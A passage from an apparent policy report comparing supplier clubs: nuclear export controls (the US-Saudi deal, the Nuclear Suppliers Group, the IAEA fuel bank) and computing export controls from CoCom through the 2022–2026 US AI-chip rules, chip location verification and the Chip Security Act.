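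The two governments have instead written a separate inspection text. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with as little as two hours' notice if they were already there, or 24 hours otherwise. But the text covers only sites that come under the deal. According to an Arms Control Association (2026) issue brief that urged senators to reject the deal, the Additional Protocol would add access to undeclared sites, mines and centrifuge research that uses no uranium, as well as sampling over wide areas. The news report describes the same central gap. Inspectors would have extra powers at plants where Americans are already working, but not at undeclared sites like those where Iraq hid its programme.

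*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) gives the agreement a qualified defence. Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent, well short of weapons grade, without American consent. A joint study must weigh the risk of proliferation before any enrichment starts, and American companies may not pass on secret designs. The terms also in effect give Washington a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". His approval is weaker evidence because he is running for UN secretary-general and needs at least the acquiescence of the United States, though he may still be right.

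Saudi Arabia is breaking no rule, because the Additional Protocol is voluntary. But the United States asks different things of different countries. In 2020 Trump urged every country to adopt the protocol. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted it and given up enrichment to obtain an American agreement in 2009. Saudi Arabia got easier terms, even though its crown prince has said the kingdom will build nuclear weapons if Iran does.

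Saudi Arabia's bargaining position probably explains this better than any technical difference. *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that supporters in the Senate expected Riyadh to turn to China if the United States refused, and that the White House stressed the gains for American industry. A buyer with money and a second supplier could negotiate lighter inspection. In return, the United States obtained influence over the Saudi programme. White House officials have also said that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, agreements that normalise relations with Israel, although the text of the deal contains no such condition. Access to the technology can therefore depend on a supplier's foreign policy as well as on a buyer's acceptance of inspection.

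On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against advancing a resolution to block the Saudi deal. The resolution's Democratic sponsors said they would try again once their party controlled Congress. The United Arab Emirates' own agreement entitles them to seek terms as favourable as any the United States gives another non-nuclear state in the Middle East, so the Saudi exception may not remain the only one.

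## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the international fuel bank

Saudi Arabia won lighter inspection partly because it could buy its reactors elsewhere. Exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to stop buyers from playing them off against one another like this. The group is the clearest example of a supplier club, and developing countries have long called it a cartel. The IAEA later opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, partly in response to this criticism.

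### Seven governments in London

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. IAEA inspectors had never had access to the reactor. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

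Some exporters already met as the Zangger Committee, which kept a "trigger list" of equipment that members would sell only under inspection. The list did not cover know-how. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was not on the committee, and American officials feared that members would ignore the list if France sold the same goods without conditions.

In August 1974 two of Kissinger's advisers, Iklé and Lord, asked him to choose between a conference of seven large exporters and one of about 16 countries, including India (*Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). They thought the larger meeting would "diminish the appearance of a suppliers' cartel", and that Japan might dislike attending a small "cartel-like" one. But they also thought India would probably play "a spoiling role", and that the other countries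 could more easily agree on how to deal with India if it wasn't there. Kissinger chose the small meeting.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* reported broad agreement that buyers should promise not to use their purchases for nuclear explosives.

France had nearly stayed away. Its diplomats told the Americans that they did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and West Germany would come only if France did. Kissinger won them over with three promises, recorded in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975): the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential.

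The records show that the founders worried more about looking like a cartel than about being one. Secrecy made them look more like one. By September 1977, American diplomats saw some merit in publishing the rules to answer talk of a "secret cartel", according to the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). They suspected that outsiders imagined the rules to be stricter than they were. The Dutch and the Swedes, who had joined in 1976, were also uneasy about the secrecy.

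### What the exporters agreed

The IAEA published the guidelines, which 15 governments had sent it, in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. They were not binding in international law. Under them, an exporter would sell items on the trigger list only if the buyer promised not to make nuclear explosives, guarded the material and accepted IAEA inspection of what it had bought. The buyer also needed the exporter's permission to resell the goods, or to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent in an imported plant. Exporters would show "restraint" in selling the technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

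The guidelines had one large gap, because a country could buy a reactor, let inspectors into it, and run a secret plant elsewhere. Canada wanted to close the gap with "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer would have to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. France refused, because this would have imposed the treaty's obligations on countries that, like France, had not signed it. Under the consensus rule, France's refusal blocked the proposal. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, finds that Britain counted four of the seven in favour and expected two more to follow if France gave way.

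The full group then did not meet for more than 13 years, for several reasons, including a change in American priorities under President Carter and concern that the group looked like a cartel. French officials argued that another meeting would revive the feeling among non-members that the suppliers were ganging up on them.

Pakistan benefited from this gap. British officials knew as early as 1976 that it might be seeking inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also drive uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Inverters were not on the trigger list, and from 1978 Britain had no active group of suppliers in which to propose adding them. It controlled its own exports and approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. In 1981 it took a proposal on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee instead, partly because developing countries were less likely to attack that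 body as discriminatory. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have produced earlier and more consistent controls. Avoiding the appearance of a cartel therefore weakened export controls, though nobody can say whether better controls would have stopped Pakistan.

The group met again in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. By then France was preparing to join the treaty, and in 1992 the members finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons. They also agreed on controls for dual-use goods such as inverters.

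Members now notify one another when they refuse to sell a dual-use item, and the others are expected to consult before selling the same item to the same buyer. These notices let members see who is undercutting the others by selling on looser conditions, much as sales data let the DRAM makers see who was undercutting on price.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven members to 15 by 1978 and now has 48. Newcomers need the consent of every member. In 1977 the State Department valued this rule because it would keep out countries that might block stricter guidelines. The rule also lets the states that control the technology choose who helps set the terms of its sale.

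### The promise of peaceful technology

Developing countries' main complaint was that the group overrode the access guarantee in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could sign the treaty, open everything to inspectors and still be refused an enrichment plant by exporters. Iran held in the 1970s that withholding any nuclear assistance from a treaty member violated this right. France's role was also awkward, because it helped decide what treaty members could buy while refusing to join the treaty.

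The group's defenders reply that Article IV does not entitle a country to any particular equipment, and that the treaty also forbids the nuclear powers to help others get the bomb. The same enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or weapons material. Their reading of the treaty is reasonable, but the exporters adopted it without consulting the countries that had signed because of Article IV.

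Their better argument concerns competition. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, while France was selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. Neither Brazil nor Pakistan had signed the treaty. In a 1976 article, Senator Abraham Ribicoff called these plants a "sweetener" that helped the Europeans sell reactors (the article is among the White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement*, 1976). Canada stopped its nuclear exports to India and lost the business because the United States did not do the same.

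An exporter that was alone in insisting on strict conditions could therefore expect to lose orders without making anyone safer. French officials said they were willing to harmonise the rules so that no supplier would gain a commercial advantage from lax ones. *Pages 13-18 from FCO 66754* (2023), a summary of the British record of the June 1975 meeting, likewise gives the aim as common rules to avoid unfair competition.

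Under this defence, the group does exist to limit competition, but whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of competition. If exporters stop competing on how little inspection they ask for, the buyer loses a concession that put its neighbours at risk, whereas it just pays more if they stop competing on price.

### Did the exporters gain?

Ribicoff wanted to go further and divide up the reactor market. Under the version he thought most practical, each exporting country would be guaranteed a minimum of sales each year, based largely on its capacity to build reactors. Buyers would send their orders to the IAEA, and the suppliers would share them out. No supplier would then need to offer a reprocessing plant to win a contract. Fixed market shares like these suit a cartel best, although Ribicoff's purpose was to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

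Ribicoff dealt openly with the objections, which are summarised in an abstract of his article, *Market-sharing approach to the world nuclear sales problem*. Buyers might see a "nuclear cartel" and refuse to deal with it. Under American law, competitors who divide a market also commit an offence, whatever their reasons. Ribicoff thought a treaty approved by the Senate would probably protect the companies, but a voluntary arrangement made at the president's request might not.

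The suppliers never adopted his plan. Their guidelines set no prices or quotas and did not divide orders among countries, so the group lacks the central feature of an ordinary cartel. The strongest exporter did not do especially well either. American companies had traditionally held about 70 per cent of the world market, but in 1975 they won four of the eight reactor orders that went to foreign suppliers, while West Germany won three and Switzerland one. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Domestic Council and National Security Council Staffs* warned that each lost order also reduced American leverage over safeguards. France later gave up its sale to Pakistan.

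The evidence of a gain is better in the fuel business. When Kissinger's advisers considered how to win over France, one of their arguments was that the spread of enrichment plants would undermine French investments in enrichment. Limiting sales of fuel plants protected the companies that already had them. Today four groups, based in Russia, western Europe, France and China, do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment. The high cost of building a plant would have kept the number small anyway, and there seems to be no good estimate of how much the guidelines added to profits.

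Parts of the nuclear industry did form cartels at the time, outside the suppliers' meetings. From 1972 uranium producers in Canada, Australia, South Africa, France and Britain secretly fixed prices and divided up sales, with help from some of their governments. Britain, France and West Germany also set up a joint company, United Reprocessors, to assign reprocessing contracts to their plants in rotation, and the European Commission allowed it. So some of the countries agreeing on safeguards in London were also protecting their companies from competition. A country that bought both uranium and reactors had some reason to suspect that the safeguards were a pretext, although this does not prove that they were.

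### An exception for India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade because India had nuclear weapons and would not open all its nuclear plants to inspection. Russia was the first to test the rule, when it shipped fuel to India's Tarapur power station in 2001. Thirty-two of the group's 34 members had told Russia that the shipment would break its commitments, but it suffered no serious penalty.

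The United States preferred to change the rule. Under a deal that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in 2005, India would accept permanent inspection of 14 of its 22 power reactors built or under construction. It would also adopt an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and not spread fuel-making technology. In return, the United States would persuade the group to let its members trade with the inspected part of India's programme.

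Several smaller members objected when the group met in August 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They wanted, among other things, a clause ending the trade automatically if India tested another bomb. Bush and his Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, lobbied governments directly, and on 6 September the group approved the exemption without the clause. The members agreed instead to consult if India tests.

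The exemption gave inspectors access to Indian reactors they had never seen, which decades of refusing to trade had not achieved. But eight reactors stayed closed to them, and critics pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. India also got most of what the treaty offers to states that give up nuclear weapons, while keeping its own. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China then sold Pakistan two more reactors, saying that they came under an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004. Other members doubted this but could not stop the sale.

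If the aim was to sell reactors to India, the results have been poor, since American companies have yet to build one there under the deal. India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* explains that one obstacle was a 2010 law that could make suppliers pay for accidents, which India repealed only in December 2025. *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* (2026) suggests that Japan fared no better. Uranium sellers have better prospects, since a new deal with Australia opens the world's largest known reserves to India, according to Mukherji (2026) in *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*.

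India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016. This time China objected, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some other governments also wanted common criteria for countries outside the treaty. The group's rules make treaty membership a factor to consider, so both sides could cite them. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reports that India was still outside the group when Slovakia restated its support during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. India can already buy reactors and fuel, but it lacks a say in the rules and a vote it could use to keep Pakistan out.

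Power explains these outcomes better than the rules do. Every member has the same formal veto, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for about two weeks against American pressure, while China has held out for ten years. The rules still mattered, because the 1992 rule meant that the United States had to ask 44 other governments for an exception and India had to offer something in return. A future club of chip exporters that decided by consensus could expect much the same. The veto would protect members strong enough to use it, but buyers would have no veto.

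### Guaranteed fuel and the fear of a second cartel

Nuclear fuel also gave exporters power over their customers. A country that agrees not to enrich uranium has to buy its fuel from someone who does, and suppliers have sometimes failed to provide it. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that it could not take enrichment orders for power stations sold after that year. In 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply even under existing agreements, and the United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur power station, which it had built and promised to supply. France supplied the fuel instead until it too began to require full-scope safeguards.

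A declassified American strategy paper in the National Security Archive's collection paired export restraint with guarantees of long-term fuel supply "at economical prices" for countries that accepted non-proliferation constraints. Cleary reviews American efforts in the 1970s to influence Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making*, and concludes that optimism about talking countries out of fuel-making is misplaced.

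The idea returned in 2004, when President Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. This would have permanently limited fuel making to the countries already doing it. Meanwhile, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts to look for arrangements that more countries could accept.

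Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, appeared in February 2005. It set out five steps, from modest to ambitious:

1. strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government backing;
2. have the IAEA guarantee supply, for instance through a fuel bank;
3. persuade the owners of existing plants to bring in other countries voluntarily;
4. build new plants under joint ownership, region by region;
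5. move towards a nuclear fuel cycle with much stronger international control.

The experts judged each option by whether it would reduce the risk of new weapons and whether buyers could rely on it. They acknowledged that the fuel market was working well, so a guarantee would matter mainly to a country that feared losing its supply for political reasons. They recognised that a binding ban on purely national plants would change the scope of Article IV.

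Many developing countries expected a second cartel, this time of fuel makers. In 2006 six governments with enrichment industries proposed guaranteeing fuel supplies to countries that chose not to make their own. The states that already enriched uranium would have kept their plants, and everyone else would have become a permanent customer. Argentina announced that year that it would revive its enrichment programme, and South Africa, Canada and Australia showed interest in enrichment. Some of this was ordinary commercial planning, but the prospect of being shut out later probably encouraged countries to start enriching while they could.

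Joint ownership would have answered the objection more fully, because customers would also have become owners, but it would not necessarily have given them the technology. Iran bought a stake in the French-led Eurodif enrichment plant in the 1970s but received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Governments chose the fuel bank, which required much less of the existing producers.

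### The bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered 50 million dollars from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank, provided that governments contributed another 100 million. The United States gave nearly 50 million dollars, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates 10 million dollars each, and Norway 5 million dollars. Kazakhstan provided the site, at a metallurgical plant in the city of Oskemen.

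When the IAEA's Board voted in 2009 on a similar reserve in Russia, eight developing countries opposed it. The Board approved the IAEA's own bank in December 2010, with 28 members in favour, six abstaining and none against. The bank may have met less opposition because the IAEA would own the fuel and countries using the bank would keep their right to make fuel themselves.

The bank received its uranium in late 2019 from companies in France and Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with, enriched to just under 5 per cent. About 61 tonnes of that is uranium. A large reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs roughly 20 tonnes a year, so the bank could keep one running for about three years. The stock is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 8,000 tonnes that the world's reactors use each year.

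An IAEA member can buy from the bank if it meets all these conditions:

- it has lost its supply of fuel for a power station for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial;
- it cannot get a replacement on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards;
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its nuclear material, and the Board is not considering a problem with its safeguards.

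The IAEA's Director General decides whether a country qualifies, so the Board does not vote on each request. The buyer pays the market price in advance, which allows the IAEA to restock. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the spent fuel or pass the material on without the IAEA's consent. No country is known to have bought uranium from the bank.

### What a guarantee of last resort changes

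Three years' fuel would give a country with one or two reactors time to find another supplier or settle its dispute with the current one. A supplier that knows this has less to gain from a cut-off, so the reserve may deter cut-offs without ever being used. But it would also go unused if nobody had needed it, and fuel suppliers have seldom cut off a customer that met the bank's conditions.

The fuel bank's guarantee is weak in other respects. The bank supplies uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must turn into fuel assemblies made for the buyer's reactor design before it can be used. Often only one or two companies can do this. If the company that cut off the buyer also makes its assemblies, the bank does not solve the problem. The bank is also in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China, both large fuel suppliers.

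The eligibility rules also exclude the countries most likely to have their supply cut off. India would presumably not qualify because part of its programme is closed to inspectors, even though the Nuclear Suppliers Group lets members sell to it. A country in a dispute with the Board over inspections would lose access just when its suppliers were reconsidering sales. These exclusions are sensible if the aim is to avoid fuelling a weapons programme, but an excluded country would see the guarantee as one more benefit that the strong states could withdraw.

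The bank also doesn't give buyers a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, enrichment technology or protection against a general rise in prices. A similar reserve of computing power for AI would be harder to maintain, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while uranium can be stored for decades.

There is little sign so far that the bank has persuaded any country to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates gave it up the year before the Board approved the bank. Saudi Arabia negotiated its 2026 agreement with the United States more than six years after the first uranium reached Oskemen, and still insisted on keeping the option to enrich.

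## Export controls, from CoCom to AI chips

Unlike nuclear technology, which has one obvious military use, computers, machine tools and chips have thousands of uses, most of them harmless. For more than 40 years, Western governments tried to keep the best of these goods from the Soviet bloc without ruining their own exporters. They worked through a committee known as CoCom, which closed in 1994. The United States now controls exports of AI chips with many of the same methods, but largely on its own authority.

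### A veto over every sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. By the end, its members were all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty, and its members met in secret.

CoCom's members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses, such as fast computers. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. A member could approve sales of the less sensitive items by itself, but it had to ask the committee for an exception to sell anything more advanced, and a single objection could stop the sale. Nuclear exporters need consensus to change their rules, but CoCom's members needed it for individual contracts as well.

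The committee granted most requests for exceptions. By the late 1970s members were making more than a thousand requests a year, and the United States made the most. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused to agree to significant exceptions for Soviet buyers until 1989, which showed that one member could close a market to all the others.

CoCom had no inspectors and no penalties. In CoCom's early years, the United States could threaten to end aid to a country that shipped embargoed goods, under a 1951 law called the Battle Act. The threat mattered less as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions that members applied to China but not to the Soviet Union. Washington objected, but most of the other members followed Britain.

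### American rules on foreign soil

The United States also controlled what happened to its goods after they left the country. A foreign company needed an American licence to resell American equipment abroad, or to sell abroad certain products made with American parts or know-how, even to a buyer in another allied country. Around the start of 1984, IBM reminded its British customers that such rules applied to its larger computers. Paddy Ashdown, a Liberal member of parliament, campaigned against them as an infringement of British sovereignty.

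The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to western Europe. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for it. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way in November. Europeans noticed that American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviet Union throughout the dispute.

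In the mid-1960s the United States held back a powerful Control Data computer even from an ally, France, which wanted it for its nuclear weapons programme. The refusal helped to create a rival supplier. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. The company it created, CII, depended heavily on the state and lasted only ten years before merging with Honeywell Bull.

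### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, shipped eight large milling machines to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape propellers very precisely, which helps make submarines quieter. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the sellers described a simpler model in the export papers.

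A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong. When the story came out in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying from the parent companies. Norwegian police had meanwhile found that other western European companies' machines had also gone to the Soviet Union with Kongsberg controls.

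The first delivery had gone unreported for about three years. As in the memory-chip cartel, it was an insider who reported it. Analysts still disagree about how much harm the deliveries did. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and the Walker spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear the submarines.

### Whether CoCom served American companies

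Allied companies suspected that American officials delayed their applications while American competitors pursued the same customers. The suspicion was reasonable, because an exporter had to describe its planned sale to a committee of governments whose companies might want the contract. The sanctions on Toshiba came while American and Japanese chip makers were fighting over market share, and many in Japan saw a commercial motive.

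The results, however, do not look much like a cartel run for American industry. American companies generally faced stricter licensing than their allied competitors, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that the controls had cost the American economy 9.3 billion dollars and eliminated 188,000 jobs in 1985. The US government gained most of the power, while American exporters bore much of the loss. Companies still benefited when a veto blocked a competitor's exports, and outsiders could seldom tell whether that benefit was the reason for the veto.

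### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

CoCom's members closed it in March 1994 because the bloc it targeted no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each government then decides for itself what to license. Members report some of their refusals, but another member may still allow a sale that the first refused.

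This removed the American veto over other countries' contracts but left every member, including Russia, with a veto over the control lists. Russia has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most other members were by then restricting their own exports to Russia, so Russia had a say in the common list while being a target of their controls.

In 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the United States, among others, got around it by adopting closely matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. The United States waived its licence requirement for many exports of these goods to countries with equivalent rules. Governments that agree can still act quickly this way, but countries outside the group have less of a forum in which to object.

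### The rules of October 2022

The United States restricted AI chips without waiting for Wassenaar. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It also restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers. According to a later official rule (copy at frtracker.app), the reasons included surveillance, electronic warfare and intelligent weapons.

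The controls apply to chips made abroad with American technology, which include practically all advanced chips. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese designer can therefore need an American licence. This goes further than the re-export rules that annoyed Europeans in the 1980s, because the chip may never have been in the United States.

Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American pressure. That pressure revived a suspicion from the CoCom years that the United States used export controls to favour its own companies. Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, said in December 2022 that China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's sales but at least 25 per cent of its American competitors' sales.

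Nvidia responded to the first rules by selling China chips just below the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. BIS also began to require licences for exports to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China, including some that the United States did not regard as adversaries.

### Three tiers of country

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended export licensing for AI chips to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule, which also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

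The rule's limits were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Dividing the limits by this number converts them into H100s.

| Tier | Countries | Main terms |
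|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with extra room for approved companies |
| Third | Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Almost no legal access |

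Small purchases did not count toward the national cap. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* gives the limit for these purchases as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. A middle-tier government could also double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

A single approval let a large cloud company from the first tier place up to 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in Poland, more than the basic cap allowed all of Poland's own buyers combined. The easiest way for a middle-tier country to get a lot of compute would therefore have been to let an American incumbent own it.

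The rule's defenders could cite smuggling and Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad as reasons for it. The approval scheme also gave data-centre owners a reason to improve their security. But the tiers let one government grant, expand or withdraw access to compute. Polish companies had no vote on the cap, and Poland was outside the first tier despite belonging to NATO and the European Union.

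Poland and Switzerland objected, and the European Commission said that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule too. Microsoft, which would have benefited from the exemption for cloud companies, warned that customers in the middle tier would turn to China. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for a lower limit on purchases without a licence. Companies at the frontier evidently disagreed about what was in their interest, or about the danger.

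The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and then made deals case by case. In November 2025 it allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The rule had at least let buyers in the middle tier read their terms in advance. Under these deals, a rich country with something to offer could get much better terms than its tier had allowed, but smaller countries had no published entitlement.

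### The rules in December 2026

The government formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in the same document that introduced new controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules that have applied since 19 November.

Exporters again need licences to send advanced AI chips to the country groups covered by the 2023 rules, and now also need them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold to these five countries would end up elsewhere.

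The other main change concerns rented compute. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is meant to close a gap. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been training models in places like Malaysia and Thailand.

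In the five newly listed countries, a buyer headquartered in the United States can qualify for chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one. This exception has a security rationale, because American courts can punish an American company more easily, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia's own market.

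Those affected have few ways to contest any of this. The rule took effect without prior consultation, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen that before.

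China can buy some older chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, allows case-by-case review of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China will not use factory capacity needed for American orders (Federal Register, 2026). President Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Because these terms also protect domestic customers and raise revenue for the Treasury, the controls are harder to defend as purely a safety measure.

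### Finding out where a chip is

An export licence does little if nobody knows where the chip went afterwards. Smugglers often buy chips through a shell company in a third country, then relabel them and ship them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how to check a chip's location using the speed of light.

A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, and the server times the round trip. The chip can be no further away than

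distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and signing the reply takes time.

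Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A reply to a server there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China for certain, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

The chip's holder can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its secret key and had another machine answer in its place. A slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. The method does not reveal what the chip is computing, so it protects the owner's secrets but cannot verify a limit on training.

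The cost looks modest. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. They thought the change to the chips' software might cost less than $1 million.

Whoever runs the servers would learn roughly where every participating chip is. If the American government or Nvidia runs them, other countries would be showing a competitor where their AI industry is located. An international body could use the same technique, so the objection is mostly to who holds the data.

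### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passage in Congress, would require such checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025. The version they introduced would have given chip makers 180 days to add location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted. Commerce can choose timed signals, periodic inspections or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements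 by the companies themselves. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, sensibly points out that periodic inspections are weak unless they come at short notice, since a holder who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

The sponsors come from both parties and mostly argue that smuggled chips strengthen China's armed forces. Three companies that also support the bill, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and raise chip sales. They acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop location technology, according to an NBC report relayed by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency.

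The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The low estimates of the cost and Nvidia's own documentation make the claim of infeasibility hard to accept.

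The industry's worry about trust is more serious. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and other buyers might avoid a chip that reports its location to a foreign government. Customers may also reasonably fear that a later law will require an off switch in the chips, though this bill does not.

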